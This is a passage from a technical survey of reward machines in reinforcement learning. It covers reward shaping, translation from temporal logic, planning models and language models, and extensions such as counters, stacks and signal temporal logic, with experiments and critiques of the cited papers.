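| also a tiny reward for re-entering known squares | 0.06 / 0.18 | 0.07 / 0.55 | 0.02 / 0.62 |
| also a tiny penalty for each step off the path | 0.00 / 0.17 | 0.00 / 0.55 | 0.00 / 0.58 |

Rewards for progress along the path sharply raised success for agents with the two stronger memories, and made the bonus useless or harmful. When there was no bonus, equally frequent rewards for re-entering known squares ruined learning. The penalty for stepping off the path was even worse. An agent can avoid it entirely, so it doesn't change the best policy, but the agents learned to stay on squares they knew to be safe for all 128 steps and never found the goal. A matching penalty in a different task, a corridor with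 an object to remember, did not cause this collapse, because the agent had no comparable place to stay without being penalized.

So a reward can leave the optimal policy unchanged and still stop an agent from finding it. The experiments do not test shaping from a reward machine, because Malegaonkar and colleagues use the machines only to analyse the tasks and do not give them to the agents. Their analysis does suggest a limit of the automated method. They call a reward "potentially sparse" if adding some potential would improve an agent that maximises only its next reward. The coffee task's reward is potentially sparse, because such an agent gets 0 for almost every move and so chooses at random.

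The automated potential depends only on the machine state. In u₀, every uneventful step adds 0.09 to the reward whichever way the agent walks, so the agent still has to find the coffee machine by trial and error. A potential that also depended on the agent's square could fix this by making each step towards the coffee machine earn more than a step away from it.

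## How does a task description become a reward machine?

CRM, HRM and automated shaping all start from a finished reward machine. A designer can create one by drawing the states and transitions directly, writing a formula or regular expression and running a translator, giving a planner a model of the domain, or describing the task in English to a language model.

### Drawing the machine by hand

Drawing the machine works well for small tasks. McIlraith shows one for bringing both coffee and mail to the office, with a state for each combination the agent might have collected: nothing, only coffee, only mail, or both. One arrow leaves the first state on coffee and another on mail. If both were true in the same step, the label would satisfy both conditions and the next state would be undefined. This is harmless on a map where no square has both, but it is an easy mistake to make. The designer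 has to check every state for such overlaps and for labels that satisfy no condition.

A reward machine can also impose an order that the task does not require. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, point out that learning then converges to the best policy for the machine, which may not be the best policy for the task. For example, if the machine requires coffee before mail, an agent that starts beside the mail room has to fetch the coffee first and then come back for the mail.

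### Temporal logic on finite traces

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for statements about sequences over time. Its version for finite sequences, LTLf, suits episodes that end. The designer writes a formula specifying which label traces count as success, and a translator produces the machine states from it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes LTL as declarative, because a formula states what should happen, and reward machines as procedural, because they define how the agent earns its reward. LTL over infinite sequences can express objectives that reward machines cannot.

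An LTLf formula combines propositions with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and temporal operators:

| Operator | True at a given step if |
|---|---|
| X φ ("next") | there is a next step and φ is true there |
| N φ ("weak next") | the trace ends here, or φ is true at the next step |
| φ U ψ ("until") | ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every step before that |
| F φ ("eventually") | φ is true now or at some later step |
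| G φ ("always") | φ is true now and at every later step |
| φ R ψ ("release") | ψ is true up to and including the first step where φ is true, or to the end of the trace if φ never is |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first step. X and U are enough to define the other temporal operators. For example, F φ is short for "true U φ", and G φ is short for "¬F ¬φ".

McIlraith writes "do not vacuum while someone is sleeping" as G ¬(vacuum ∧ sleeping). Another of her household rules is that the bath must be between 38 and 43 degrees immediately before someone gets in. This rule becomes G(¬X enters ∨ warm), which means that at every step, either nobody gets in at the next step or the bath is at the right temperature now.

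The difference between "next" and "later" is easy to miss. McIlraith's slides give F(key ∧ X open) for "eventually hold the key, and then have the door open". X refers to the next step, so an agent that unlocks the door, puts the key down and then opens the door does not satisfy the formula. It does satisfy F(key ∧ X F open), which allows the door to be open at any later step.

### Rewriting the formula after each event

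Take the task "avoid decorations until coffee, then avoid them until the office", with c for coffee, o for office and d for decoration. In LTLf it is

φ₀ = ¬d U (c ∧ ¬d ∧ X φ₁), where φ₁ = ¬d U (o ∧ ¬d).

The X means that the office has to come at least one step after the coffee.

One way to build the machine is to read a label and rewrite the formula into whatever the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. The rules are:

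- A proposition becomes "true" if it is in the label and "false" if it is not.
- ¬, ∧ and ∨ stay in place and apply to the rewritten parts.
- X φ becomes φ.
- φ U ψ becomes ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ)), where φ′ and ψ′ are the rewritten forms of φ and ψ.

Suppose the agent starts with φ₀ and the first label is {c}. On the right of the U, c and ¬d become true and X φ₁ becomes φ₁, which leaves φ₁. On the left, ¬d becomes true, which leaves φ₀. The result is φ₁ ∨ φ₀. Any trace that satisfies φ₀ reaches the office without touching a decoration, so it also satisfies φ₁, and the result simplifies to φ₁. Without simplifications like this one, the formula can grow with every label, and the translator may never finish.

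The other labels give:

| Formula before | Label | Formula after |
|---|---|---|
| φ₀ | neither c nor d | φ₀ |
| φ₀ | c but not d | φ₁ |
| φ₀ | d | false |
| φ₁ | neither o nor d | φ₁ |
| φ₁ | o but not d | true |
| φ₁ | d | false |

Only four formulas appear. Turning φ₀ into the machine state u₀, φ₁ into u₁, and "true" and "false" into terminal states gives the reward machine for the coffee task, with its two ordinary states. The transition into "true" gives a reward of 1, and all others give 0.

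If the episode ends while an "until" or "eventually" is still unfulfilled, the trace fails. A remaining "always" counts as satisfied, since no step is left that could break it. (A full translator also has to record that X requires another step, which the simple rule loses in formulas such as X G φ.)

### When a later event can undo success

A designer might instead write "get coffee, then reach the office, and always avoid decorations":

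ψ₀ = F(c ∧ X F o) ∧ G ¬d.

After the agent gets the coffee, F o ∧ G ¬d remains, and after it reaches the office, only G ¬d remains. G ¬d never becomes "true", because the agent could still break a decoration. Its machine state is accepting, meaning that the task has succeeded if the episode ends there, but that success can still be lost. An agent that delivers the coffee on step 5 and breaks a decoration on step 8 satisfies φ₀ but not ψ₀.

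This makes it harder to decide when to give the reward. According to *Skill Machines* (2022), the standard conversion gives a reward of 1 for accepting transitions and 0 for all others. If every step that stays in the accepting state counts as an accepting transition, the agent earns another 1 for each step it avoids decorations after the delivery. If only the first entry into the accepting state counts, the agent keeps its reward even if it later breaks a decoration.

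Taking the reward back with a later penalty does not fully solve the problem either. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on step 5 adds about 0.66 to the discounted return and a penalty of 1 on step 8 subtracts about 0.48, so the failed episode still has a return of about 0.18. The designer can end the episode at delivery, which makes the two tasks the same, or add a proposition for the end of the episode and give the reward only at that point.

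A formula is co-safe if every trace that satisfies it reaches a point after which no event can make the formula false. Here φ₀ is co-safe, but ψ₀ is not.

### One target for many languages

Some designers prefer regular expressions to logic. The coffee task is then

(¬c ∧ ¬d)* · (c ∧ ¬d) · (¬o ∧ ¬d)* · (o ∧ ¬d),

where the dot means "followed by" and the star means "any number of times". Others might use linear dynamic logic, which combines temporal logic with regular expressions. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that it would take a lot of work to write learning methods for every such language.

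In 2019, Camacho and colleagues proposed reward machines as a common target for task-specification languages. The designer describes the task in any language that has a translator to reward machines, and all the learning methods for reward machines then apply. Five languages and four learning methods would need five translators and four implementations, instead of a separate implementation for each of the twenty combinations. This works because, as *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) notes, reward machines cover both LTLf and regular expressions.

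The proposal extends to richer languages if a translator can reduce them to propositions. Olivieri and colleagues replace each arithmetic condition in their formulas, such as "within distance r of A", with a new proposition. They then automatically translate the resulting LTLf formula into a simple reward machine that records only success or failure. A solver checks the arithmetic conditions while the agent runs.

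But translating a formula into a common format cannot add structure that the formula lacks. For example, "eventually have a bridge" becomes a machine with one ordinary state and one transition to the end. CRM then has no other machine states to learn about, and HRM cannot divide the task into subtasks. Varricchione and colleagues make the same criticism of machines translated from abstract formulas.

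### How large can the machine get?

Suppose the agent has to reach n subgoals in any order, written in LTLf as F g₁ ∧ F g₂ ∧ … ∧ F gₙ. Each subgoal the agent reaches removes one term from the formula, and any subset of the terms can remain. The machine therefore needs about 2ⁿ states, which is 1,024 for ten subgoals and over a million for twenty. With ten subgoals, CRM would make about a thousand updates for every real step.

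Restricting the order of events can make the machine much smaller. In one task from *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026), an agent must visit six objects, red before blue and blue before green. If the agent could visit them in any order, there would be 64 possible subsets of visited objects. With two objects of each colour, the required order leaves only ten.

In the worst case, LTLf translation is doubly exponential. The translator can build a nondeterministic automaton, which may be exponentially larger than the formula, and then has to make it deterministic, which may be exponential again. As an example, take a building with 2ⁿ doors and n propositions b₁ to bₙ that spell out the number of the current door in binary. The agent should finish at a door it has visited before. The formula

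F(X true ∧ (b₁ ↔ F(last ∧ b₁)) ∧ … ∧ (bₙ ↔ F(last ∧ bₙ)))

expresses this, where "last" means that there is no next step and ↔ means that both sides have the same truth value. Its length grows only in proportion to n. However, the machine has to record which doors the agent has already visited, because any of them could be the last. That makes at least 2^(2ⁿ) states, or 256 for n = 3 and over four billion for n = 5.

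The coffee formula produces a much smaller machine than this, and Varricchione and colleagues call translation from LTLf straightforward. Size becomes a problem when a task has many independent parts or requires comparing events that are far apart.

### Subgoal sequences, policy sketches and SPECTRL

Some other formats are simpler than temporal logic but can express fewer tasks. A subgoal sequence, for example, is a list of events that must happen in order. It corresponds to a reward machine whose states form a chain.

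A policy sketch, which Andreas, Klein and Levine introduced in 2017, is a list of subtask names, such as "get wood, use workbench", without definitions. The learner trains one sub-policy for each name, uses it in every task whose sketch includes that name, and receives a reward only for the whole task. The designer therefore needs no event detector for the subtasks, but each sub-policy has to learn when to stop, because nothing else determines when its subtask is complete.

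SPECTRL, a 2019 language by Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, has the constructs "achieve", "ensuring", "or" and a semicolon for "and then". Its conditions return numbers that measure how well the agent meets them, such as its distance from an obstacle. The compiler produces a finite-state monitor with registers that store these numbers, which lets the monitor give partial credit for an unfinished task. A standard reward machine can score the current step with a number but has no register to store it.

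| Format | The coffee task | What the designer cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoal sequence | coffee, office | bans, alternatives, free order, loops |
| Policy sketch | the names "get coffee" and "go to office" | the same, and what the names mean |
| SPECTRL | (achieve coffee; achieve office) ensuring no decoration | endless loops, such as a patrol |
| LTLf | φ₀ | different amounts of reward for different successes |
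| Reward machine | two states and six conditions | counting without an upper limit |

For the coffee task, a plain subgoal sequence leaves out the ban on decorations. A SPECTRL specification includes it and is probably easier to write than φ₀.

### Reward machines from a planning model

A planning model is a high-level description of the domain that serves many tasks. It lists the facts that can be true, such as "has wood", and the actions that change them. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which hold after it. For each task, the designer only has to name a goal, and a planner works out the intermediate steps that a formula such as "eventually have a bridge" leaves out.

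Varricchione and colleagues use the example of the crafting gridworld, where an agent can build a rope bridge from wood and grass at a toolshed. A sequential plan has the agent get wood, then get grass, then use the toolshed. A partial-order plan fixes only the necessary order, so the agent can collect the wood and grass in either order before it goes to the toolshed.

By their account, Illanes and colleagues had already turned single plans into reward machines. Agents using those machines needed less experience to learn than a standard hierarchical learner, and partial-order plans worked better than sequential ones. But a machine built from the rope-bridge plan doesn't help an agent that starts beside the iron.

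Varricchione and colleagues therefore generate every partial-order plan for the goal and combine them in one maximally permissive reward machine. Each state is a history of facts that some plan can produce. For the bridge, a machine built from a single sequential plan needs only four states, while this one has nine: the start, three after one material, four after two materials in a particular order, and the goal.

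They prove that, from every starting state, the best policy under the permissive machine is at least as good as the best policy under any single-plan machine for the same goal. This holds because any behaviour that completes the single plan also completes the permissive machine, so the larger machine only adds choices.

The best policy under the permissive machine is also the fastest way to reach the goal, provided the planning model contains the steps of some truly fastest solution. If the model leaves out grass, for instance, the agent gets no reward for building a rope bridge, even where that would be quicker.

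#### The crafting experiment

Varricchione and colleagues tested three tasks: build a bridge, collect gold by using a bridge, and collect either gold or a gem. The gem requires an axe, which the agent makes from a stick and iron. Each task had ten maps of 41 × 41 squares. The agent received a reward of −1 for every step until it finished the task, so a higher total reward meant a shorter route. They trained one Q-learning agent per machine and map for 10 million steps, and tested it every 10,000 steps from five fixed starting positions.

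The bridge and gold tasks each had four sequential plans and two partial-order plans, while the gold-or-gem task had seven sequential plans and three partial-order plans. In all three tasks, agents with the permissive machine ended with the highest median reward, followed by those with partial-order plans and then those with sequential plans. The agents with the permissive machine took longest to converge, especially in the gold-or-gem task, because they had more alternatives to learn about.

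On one gold-or-gem map, these were the results for the permissive machine and the three partial-order plans:

| Machine | Steps to finish |
|---|---|
| Maximally permissive | 60 |
| Gem plan only | 60 |
| Gold by rope bridge only | 63 |
| Gold by iron bridge only | not finished after 10 million training steps |

The permissive machine did no better here than the best single plan, but the designer did not have to know in advance which plan that was. The overall comparison somewhat favours the permissive machine, because Varricchione and colleagues chose maps and starting positions where different plans were quicker from different places, and pooled the good and bad single-plan machines into one median. In a domain where one plan is nearly always best, its slower learning might not be worth it.

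Generating all the plans can also take a lot of computation, since their number may grow exponentially with the number of planning actions. Varricchione and colleagues suggest using a varied sample of good plans instead.

### Can a language model write the machine?

Writing a planning model takes expertise, so several groups have tried starting from plain English. *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues, 2024) presents LARL-RM, an algorithm that uses a language model only for advice. GPT-3.5-Turbo writes an automaton to separate label traces that might earn a reward from those that cannot. The agent still has to infer the reward machine from the rewards it receives, but the advice narrows the search.

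In one example, a car has to reach an intersection, J, and turn right when the light is green and no cars or pedestrians are in the way. The language model is first prompted to act as an expert in American traffic rules and explain a right turn step by step. It is then prompted to match the steps to propositions and, after that, to produce states and transitions.

The algorithm detects bad advice when the agent earns a reward on a trace that the automaton had ruled out. It adds this trace to the prompt as a counterexample and asks the model for a new automaton. In one case study, the car could take any route to its destination, but the model's automaton required it to pass through J. After a counterexample, the next automaton dropped this requirement.

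Once the algorithm reaches its query limit, it drops advice that conflicts with the rewards. It therefore converges to an optimal policy even with the worst advice, as long as episodes are long enough. With 100 environment states, a three-state reward machine and a four-state advice automaton, the proof requires episodes of 3,200 steps.

The check only catches advice that is too strict. An automaton that accepts every trace never conflicts with a reward, so the algorithm would keep it even though it gives no information.

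Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues report 30 per cent faster convergence in two case studies, with five runs per condition. When they kept incompatible advice instead of asking the model again, learning could take longer than with no advice. They do not report how often the model's first automaton was correct.

#### Generating the event detectors too

In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o writes the reward machine, a Python function to detect each event, and a short English instruction for each machine state, which the agent's policy receives as an input. For the task of unlocking a door and reaching a goal, the machine gives a reward of 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.3 for opening the door and 1 for reaching the goal. It subtracts 0.2 if the agent drops the key before opening the door.

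A second model, prompted to act as a critic, looks for missing events, unreachable states, unintended loops and rewards that the agent could exploit, and lists the changes needed. The first model then revises its answer. A person can replace the critic in any round.

This loop was enough for some environments. It produced a correct machine for the door task after three rounds, and one for a Minecraft-like world without human corrections. In three other cases, a person had to step in:

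- For a task of unlocking a door and picking up an object, the model had overlooked that the agent might drop the key.
- For a corridor with a hidden key, the first machine gave too few intermediate rewards. A person suggested rewarding the agent for entering new rooms.
- For the Meta-World robot-arm tasks, the robot learned to grasp the object and then did not move it to its destination. A person rescaled the rewards but kept the events.

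Some of the finished machines and code printed in the paper still contain errors. In the machine for the Minecraft-like task, the rewards for stone, iron and diamond are assigned to transitions that do not exist, so the machine would give 0.25 for wood and nothing afterwards. Training succeeded, so the program probably used a different version of the machine or matched rewards to transitions in some other way. An event function for another task counts the agent as having entered the goal room if it is in the leftmost five columns, which would fail on a different map.

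The printed Meta-World machine has a more serious flaw. The robot earns 0.2 for approaching the object and 0.4 for grasping it, then loses 0.4 for dropping it, which returns the machine to its first state. It can therefore gain 0.2 each time it repeats this loop. Without discounting, fifteen loops earn 3.0 from the machine, while approaching, grasping, carrying and placing the object earns 2.9. Creus Castanyer and colleagues state that none of their machines has a loop with a positive total, and their argument that the machines preserve the optimal policy depends on this. They do not report that any robot exploited the loop. A program could find such loops by adding up the rewards, so this check does not need a critic model or a human reader.

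Open models also wrote machines and detectors for 1,000 tasks in another gridworld, XLand-MiniGrid, without human corrections. Larger models were correct more often. Mistral-Small was better at the machine's structure than at the detector code, so a combined success rate would not show where the errors are. Another language model, Qwen3-30B, scored the results. It may have favoured Qwen3-32B, one of the strongest performers, because the two belong to the same family.

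#### Comparing generated machines with reference machines

Parac and colleagues measure correctness more directly. They used Gemma-4-31B on twelve tasks in three environments, with ten runs per task. The model first read all the task descriptions for an environment and produced a shared set of propositions. It then divided each task into parts, wrote a small machine for each part and combined the machines.

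They counted a generated machine as correct only if it was trace-equivalent to one written by an expert, meaning that the two give the same rewards on every possible label trace. The generated machine was correct in 114 of 120 runs (95 per cent) and malformed in the other six. The model found every necessary proposition in every run, so missing events did not cause the six failures. When the model received the expert's propositions, all 120 machines were correct.

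The tasks were fairly short, such as "pick up a ball, then a box, then another ball", and the agents in the main experiments trained on the expert-written machines. This matters little for the 114 correct generated machines, because a trace-equivalent machine would give the agents the same rewards. But the experiments do not show what happens to an agent when generation fails. A vision-language model labels the images, so the model that generates the machines writes no detector code.

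#### Finding errors without a reference

A user who has only an English description has no expert machine to compare with. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) notes that a valid formula can still mean something other than what the user intended, so checking the format is not enough. The paper measures accuracy as the probability that the output is equivalent to the intended formula.

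Larger machines may be harder to get right. *Designing FSMs Specifications from Requirements with GPT 4.0* (2026) tested general finite-state machines and found that larger machines had more faults. When the language model was told which syntactic faults it had made, it repaired them almost completely, but the paper calls this approach unrealistic.

Judging one example is often easier than judging a whole machine. *CEDAR* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether individual traces satisfy an English instruction, learns an automaton from the answers, and corrects it when a run produces a counterexample. The automaton controls the agent directly instead of giving it rewards. In one repair method from *Designing FSMs Specifications*, an expert gives the correct output for automatically chosen input sequences, and the method uses the answers to select a repair. For the coffee task, the expert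 might have to decide whether an agent should earn the reward if it reaches the office, then finds coffee, and then stops.

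## Which tasks need more than a finite machine?

A reward machine's only memory is which of its finitely many states it is in. As Toro Icarte and colleagues note, it can therefore separate histories only by a finite set of regular expressions and cannot keep an unlimited count.

Suppose the agent should deliver as many coffees as people have ordered and then press a "finished" button, which earns a reward of 1 if the numbers match. If there are never more than 20 orders, the machine needs one state for each number of outstanding orders from 0 to 20. An order moves it up one state, a delivery moves it down one, and pressing the button earns the reward only in state 0.

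If the number of orders is unbounded, no finite machine works. Among the K + 1 histories with 0, 1, 2, … K orders, at least two must leave a machine with K states in the same state. Suppose these are the histories with 3 and 7 orders. If the agent then delivers three coffees and presses the button, the machine receives the same labels from the same state, so it gives the same reward in both cases, even though the agent has finished the job only in the case with 3 orders.

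The limit depends on what the environment state already contains. If a screen in the office shows the number of outstanding orders, the labelling function can use it to set a proposition "no orders left", and a machine with one ordinary state is enough. A maximum episode length also removes the problem in principle. If at most one order arrives per step, at most 500 can arrive in 500 steps, so 501 states are enough. In such cases a finite machine can specify the task, and a richer machine is just smaller or easier to write.

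### Counters

A counting reward automaton is a finite machine with added whole-number variables called counters. Each transition can add a fixed number to a counter, and which transition the machine takes can depend on whether a counter is zero. With this kind of machine, the coffee-order task needs one ordinary state and one counter.

*Counting Reward Automata* claims that these machines can express any reward that depends on history in a way a formal language can describe. With two counters, they can simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can determine for every such machine whether the agent can ever earn the reward. Automated shaping also becomes harder, because value iteration may have to cover infinitely many counter values.

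The convergence proof for tabular Q-learning needs a finite table, so it doesn't apply if the counter has no limit. The designer can either cap the counter, so that the proof applies again, or pass the count to a neural network as a number. The network might generalise from 5 outstanding orders to 50, but there is no proof that it will.

A reward machine can also use numbers in its reward without adding memory. According to *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025), the numeric reward machines of Levina and colleagues (2024) keep true-or-false transitions but use the negative distance to the goal as a denser reward. These machines still have finitely many states, so the usual guarantees for the product MDP hold.

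### A stack

Suppose the agent takes red and blue boxes off a pile and has to put them back in reverse order. The machine has to store the whole sequence of colours. For up to ten boxes there are 2,047 possible sequences, counting the empty one, and a finite machine needs a state for each.

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack, a list where the machine can add or remove items only at the top. The machine puts a colour on the stack when the agent takes a box and removes that colour when the agent puts the box back. These machines can reward any behaviour that a deterministic context-free language can describe, a class that includes correctly nested brackets. Varricchione and colleagues also trained agents on tasks from this class.

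The agent's state now includes the stack, which has no maximum depth, so the tabular guarantee again requires a cap on depth. Showing the agent only the top few items also makes the learning problem finite, but the best policy may be worse, because a box further down can affect where the agent should go next.

### Stored values

A counting automaton needs a separate transition for each event it might receive, including each number that a sensor might report. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, avoid this by using the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML), a software monitoring language in which a specification can store a value and use it later. In one of their examples, an agent that moves north by some distance must move south by the same distance. A finite machine would need a state for every possible distance.

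The monitor's state is the part of the specification that remains to be satisfied, including any stored values. The agent receives this state and the environment state. It can earn a reward when the specification advances or when the monitor reaches a verdict.

In the main experiment, the agent visits a square that shows a number N from 1 to 10. It then has to visit B, C and D, with N visits to D. Donnelly and colleagues compared their method, RML, with counting reward automata. For N up to 3, the counting automaton with counterfactual updates learned fastest, followed by RML and then the counting automaton with plain Q-learning. Both counting versions failed for larger N, but this is little evidence about learning, because Donnelly and colleagues had built the automata only for values up to 3. An ordinary reward machine could handle all ten values with 31 non-terminal states, given a proposition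 for each number.

Another experiment tested whether the agent needs to see the monitor's state. With N fixed at 1, agents that saw it learned the task within 1,000 episodes, with or without intermediate rewards. Agents trained with RMLGym, an earlier system that hides the monitor's state, did not learn it reliably.

Donnelly and colleagues also compare the size of specifications. In their example, the agent sees the letter A some number of times, then B, and must then go to C if it saw A fewer than M times and to D otherwise. They count a constant number of branches for RML, and a number that grows with M for both ordinary reward machines and counting automata. The claim about counting automata seems wrong, because the definition of these automata lets a transition add any integer to a counter. The first A can therefore set a counter to M − 1, and each later A can subtract 1 until it reaches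 zero. A single test for zero then decides between C and D, whatever M is.

RML monitors can have infinitely many states, so Donnelly and colleagues give no general convergence guarantee. Their experiments use tasks with finitely many monitor states, where ordinary tabular learning applies.

### First-order conditions

First-order logic can state conditions about objects and quantities, using "for every" and "there is". In an example from Olivieri and colleagues, a warehouse robot has to reach a position, find the object with ID H123, and check that it weighs less than 10. The designer writes this as one formula for the solver instead of programming a separate detector for each condition.

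The full version of their logic can also compare a variable's value now with its value at the next step, which makes it undecidable in general whether a formula can be satisfied. Olivieri and colleagues therefore leave out such comparisons. Each remaining condition concerns a single moment, so it can serve as a proposition in an ordinary reward machine if the solver can handle the arithmetic or other theory involved.

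The conditions can express more, but the machine has no additional memory. The robot's task cannot include "put the box back exactly where you found it" if the position can be any pair of coordinates, because the machine has nowhere to store them. Because no memory is added, the product construction works as it does for any reward machine.

*FORM* (Ardon, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, 2024) puts first-order formulas on a reward machine's transitions, so a condition such as "the agent has visited every red ball" stays the same when the number of balls changes.

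### Real-valued signals and degrees of satisfaction

Signal temporal logic (STL) describes measurements that vary over time, such as a robot's position x. Its temporal operators can have time limits, so F[0,30] (x > 3) means that x exceeds 3 at some point in the next 30 time units. A formula also has a robustness score, which measures by how much the signal satisfies or violates it:

- for x > 3, the score is x − 3;
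- for "and", it is the smaller of the two scores, and for "or" the larger;
- for "eventually", it is the highest score in the time window, and for "always" the lowest.

If x takes the values 2.5, 3.4 and 3.1, "eventually x > 3" scores 0.4 and "always x > 3" scores −0.5.

#### STL formulas as events

*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) keeps the finite reward machine and uses signal temporal logic (STL) formulas as its propositions. In its cart-pole task, a cart must balance a pole while it moves to region A on the left, then to region B on the right, and stays there. The agent earns a reward of 1 per step at first, 2 per step after reaching A, and 10 per step in B. Some agents stayed on the left and kept collecting 2 per step.

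Gómez Ruiz and colleagues added another reward machine that ends the episode if the cart stays on the left for 300 steps, starting between steps 100 and 200. They trained ten agents with this rule and ten without. All ten agents with the rule eventually earned about 3,000 per episode, while some of the others stayed at around 800. The rule had this effect even though it cannot end an episode before step 400 of 500, so a stuck agent loses only the last part of its reward.

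Gómez Ruiz and colleagues also tested a gridworld where the agent picks up a key and opens a door. Over five runs on a 12 × 12 grid, agents with the reward machine and STL averaged a reward of 0.98, while plain PPO averaged 0.20. On a 7 × 7 grid, both averaged 0.97. The comparison does not show what STL contributed, because they did not test a reward machine with the ordinary propositions "has key" and "door open", which could express the same task.

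#### A machine for the whole formula

Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, translate entire STL formulas. Under a rule such as "after every visit to a target, return to the centre within 30 time units", each visit can start a new deadline, so their machine keeps a list of clocks. For each clock, it stores probabilities over an automaton's locations, which work like machine states. The probabilities arise because the machine treats measurements as slightly noisy, so it counts an agent near the edge of a region as partly inside and partly outside. The list can grow without limit, so Bozkurt and colleagues cap it and treat anything that doesn't fit as a failure.

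They tested the method on a cart-pole and four simulated robot arms and hands, with five runs each. In the easier task, the agent had to reach one region and then another while avoiding unsafe positions. The harder task added the 30-step return rule. The comparison agents used PPO with the STL robustness score as their reward. Each used either a recurrent network or the last 5, 50 or 500 measurements.

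On the easier task, the new method quickly reached 100 per cent success, and the comparison agents were competitive only on one robot arm. On the harder task, the comparison agents did much worse, while the new method succeeded almost every time. A version without the noise model succeeded about as often, but usually by smaller margins.

The two groups differed in both memory and reward, so the experiment does not show which mattered more. It also does not show that the task needs a list of clocks. The simulators move in discrete steps, and returning to the centre meets every outstanding deadline at once, so only the oldest deadline matters. A finite machine that combines 31 timer states with three stages for the two regions would need at most 93 ordinary states. The list is more useful when time is continuous or when different deadlines need different responses.

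#### Degrees of truth without clocks

Adalat and Belardinelli give LTLf formulas a value between 0 and 1 instead of true or false. In their cart-pole example, "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright, about 0.76 at an angle of 0.05 radians, and 0 at 0.209 radians. The value of "always balanced" is the lowest value of "balanced" so far, which the monitor stores in a register. The agent receives a graded reward at every step.

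They compared three rewards in 12 environments: the hand-written one, a true-or-false monitor and the graded monitor. The table gives average task completion, in per cent, over the whole of training for six of them:

| Environment | Hand-written | True or false | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1 | 4.8 | 94.8 |
| Pendulum | 74.4 | 45.0 | 72.1 |
| Mountain Car | 39.8 | 37.0 | 42.3 |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0 | 27.1 | 28.7 |
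| Sokoban | 50.2 | 52.0 | 53.2 |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9 | 62.2 | 59.0 |

The graded monitor beat the true-or-false one in 11 of the 12 environments, though often only slightly. It did worse in Frozen Lake, which contradicts the paper's claim that a graded monitor should always do at least as well. Adalat and Belardinelli note that in small gridworlds a distance measure can mislead the agent because it ignores obstacles. The hand-written reward was best in nine of the environments.

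Their theorem that a memoryless policy is enough also has a gap. Its product state combines the environment state with the monitor's state but leaves out the registers. Two agents in the same product state can therefore receive different rewards for the same step, depending on the lowest or highest value so far. Adding the registers to the state would fix this, but registers can take any value between 0 and 1, so a finite table could no longer cover every state.

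### Tasks that never end

A reward machine does not need a terminal state, which suits a patrol that earns 1 for each round. LTL over infinite sequences can state a different aim, such as to keep revisiting A forever. The usual automaton for this has a Büchi condition, under which a run succeeds if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often, no matter how soon or how frequently it does so.

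Discounting has the opposite effect. Suppose one policy reaches A on every 20th step forever, and another stays at A for the first ten steps and never returns. Only the first satisfies the formula. If each step at A earns 1 and γ = 0.9, the first policy has a return of 0.15 and the second has a return of 6.51.

Bozkurt and colleagues use a scheme from earlier work on LTL in which the discount factor depends on the state. In an accepting state, the agent earns a small reward r and the discount factor is 1 − r. In any other state, it earns 0 and the discount factor is 1 − r², which is much closer to 1. Time spent between accepting states therefore reduces the value of later rewards only slightly.

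| Policy | Reward 1, γ = 0.9 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| at A on every 20th step, forever | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| at A for ten steps, then never again | 6.51 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

As r approaches 0, the first return approaches 1 and the second approaches 0. These limits are the probabilities that the two policies satisfy the formula. But r = 0.1 is still too large here, and the designer cannot tell how small r must be without knowing something about the environment.

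Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with an expected return of exactly 1 satisfies the STL formula with probability 1. The proof requires the full reward at every step, so it doesn't cover tasks where the agent needs time to reach an accepting state. With r = 0.1, ten steps outside accepting states limit the return to 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. Both of their test tasks begin outside accepting states. The experiments used a fixed discount factor of 0.99, so they are evidence for the machine's memory and rewards, but not for state-dependent discounting.

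### Can an agent learn a never-ending objective from finite experience?

Under a finite-sample guarantee, the agent will probably have a nearly optimal policy after a certain number of steps. That number may depend on the size of the environment and the accuracy required, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. The standard name is a PAC guarantee, for "probably approximately correct".

Suppose a robot must never fall, and it can stand on either of two platforms. One is safe, and the other gives way with probability p at each step. A robot that stays on the safe platform never falls, but one that stays on the other eventually falls with probability 1, however small p is. If p is one in a million, the robot has a 99 per cent chance of standing on the unsafe platform for 10,000 steps without falling. For any number of steps fixed in advance, p can be small enough that the two platforms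 look the same.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2022), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that a PAC guarantee is possible only for formulas that are always settled within a fixed number of steps, such as "deliver coffee within 100 steps". This rules out "eventually deliver coffee", although a finite reward machine can easily represent it. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no PAC algorithm exists for safety objectives such as "never fall". They also show that certain kinds of translation from LTL to ordinary rewards cannot preserve the optimal policies in every environment.

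These results do not apply to a finite reward machine with a fixed discount factor, because its product MDP is an ordinary learning problem. With γ = 0.99 and a reward for each step without a fall, choosing the bad platform reduces the expected return by only about 0.01 per cent, so the agent can choose it and still be nearly optimal. The guarantee therefore comes from changing the objective, which a designer who wants the agent never to fall may not accept.

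Several replies make the change explicit or add an assumption:

- **Deadlines.** The designer can restrict the language to formulas with a fixed time limit.
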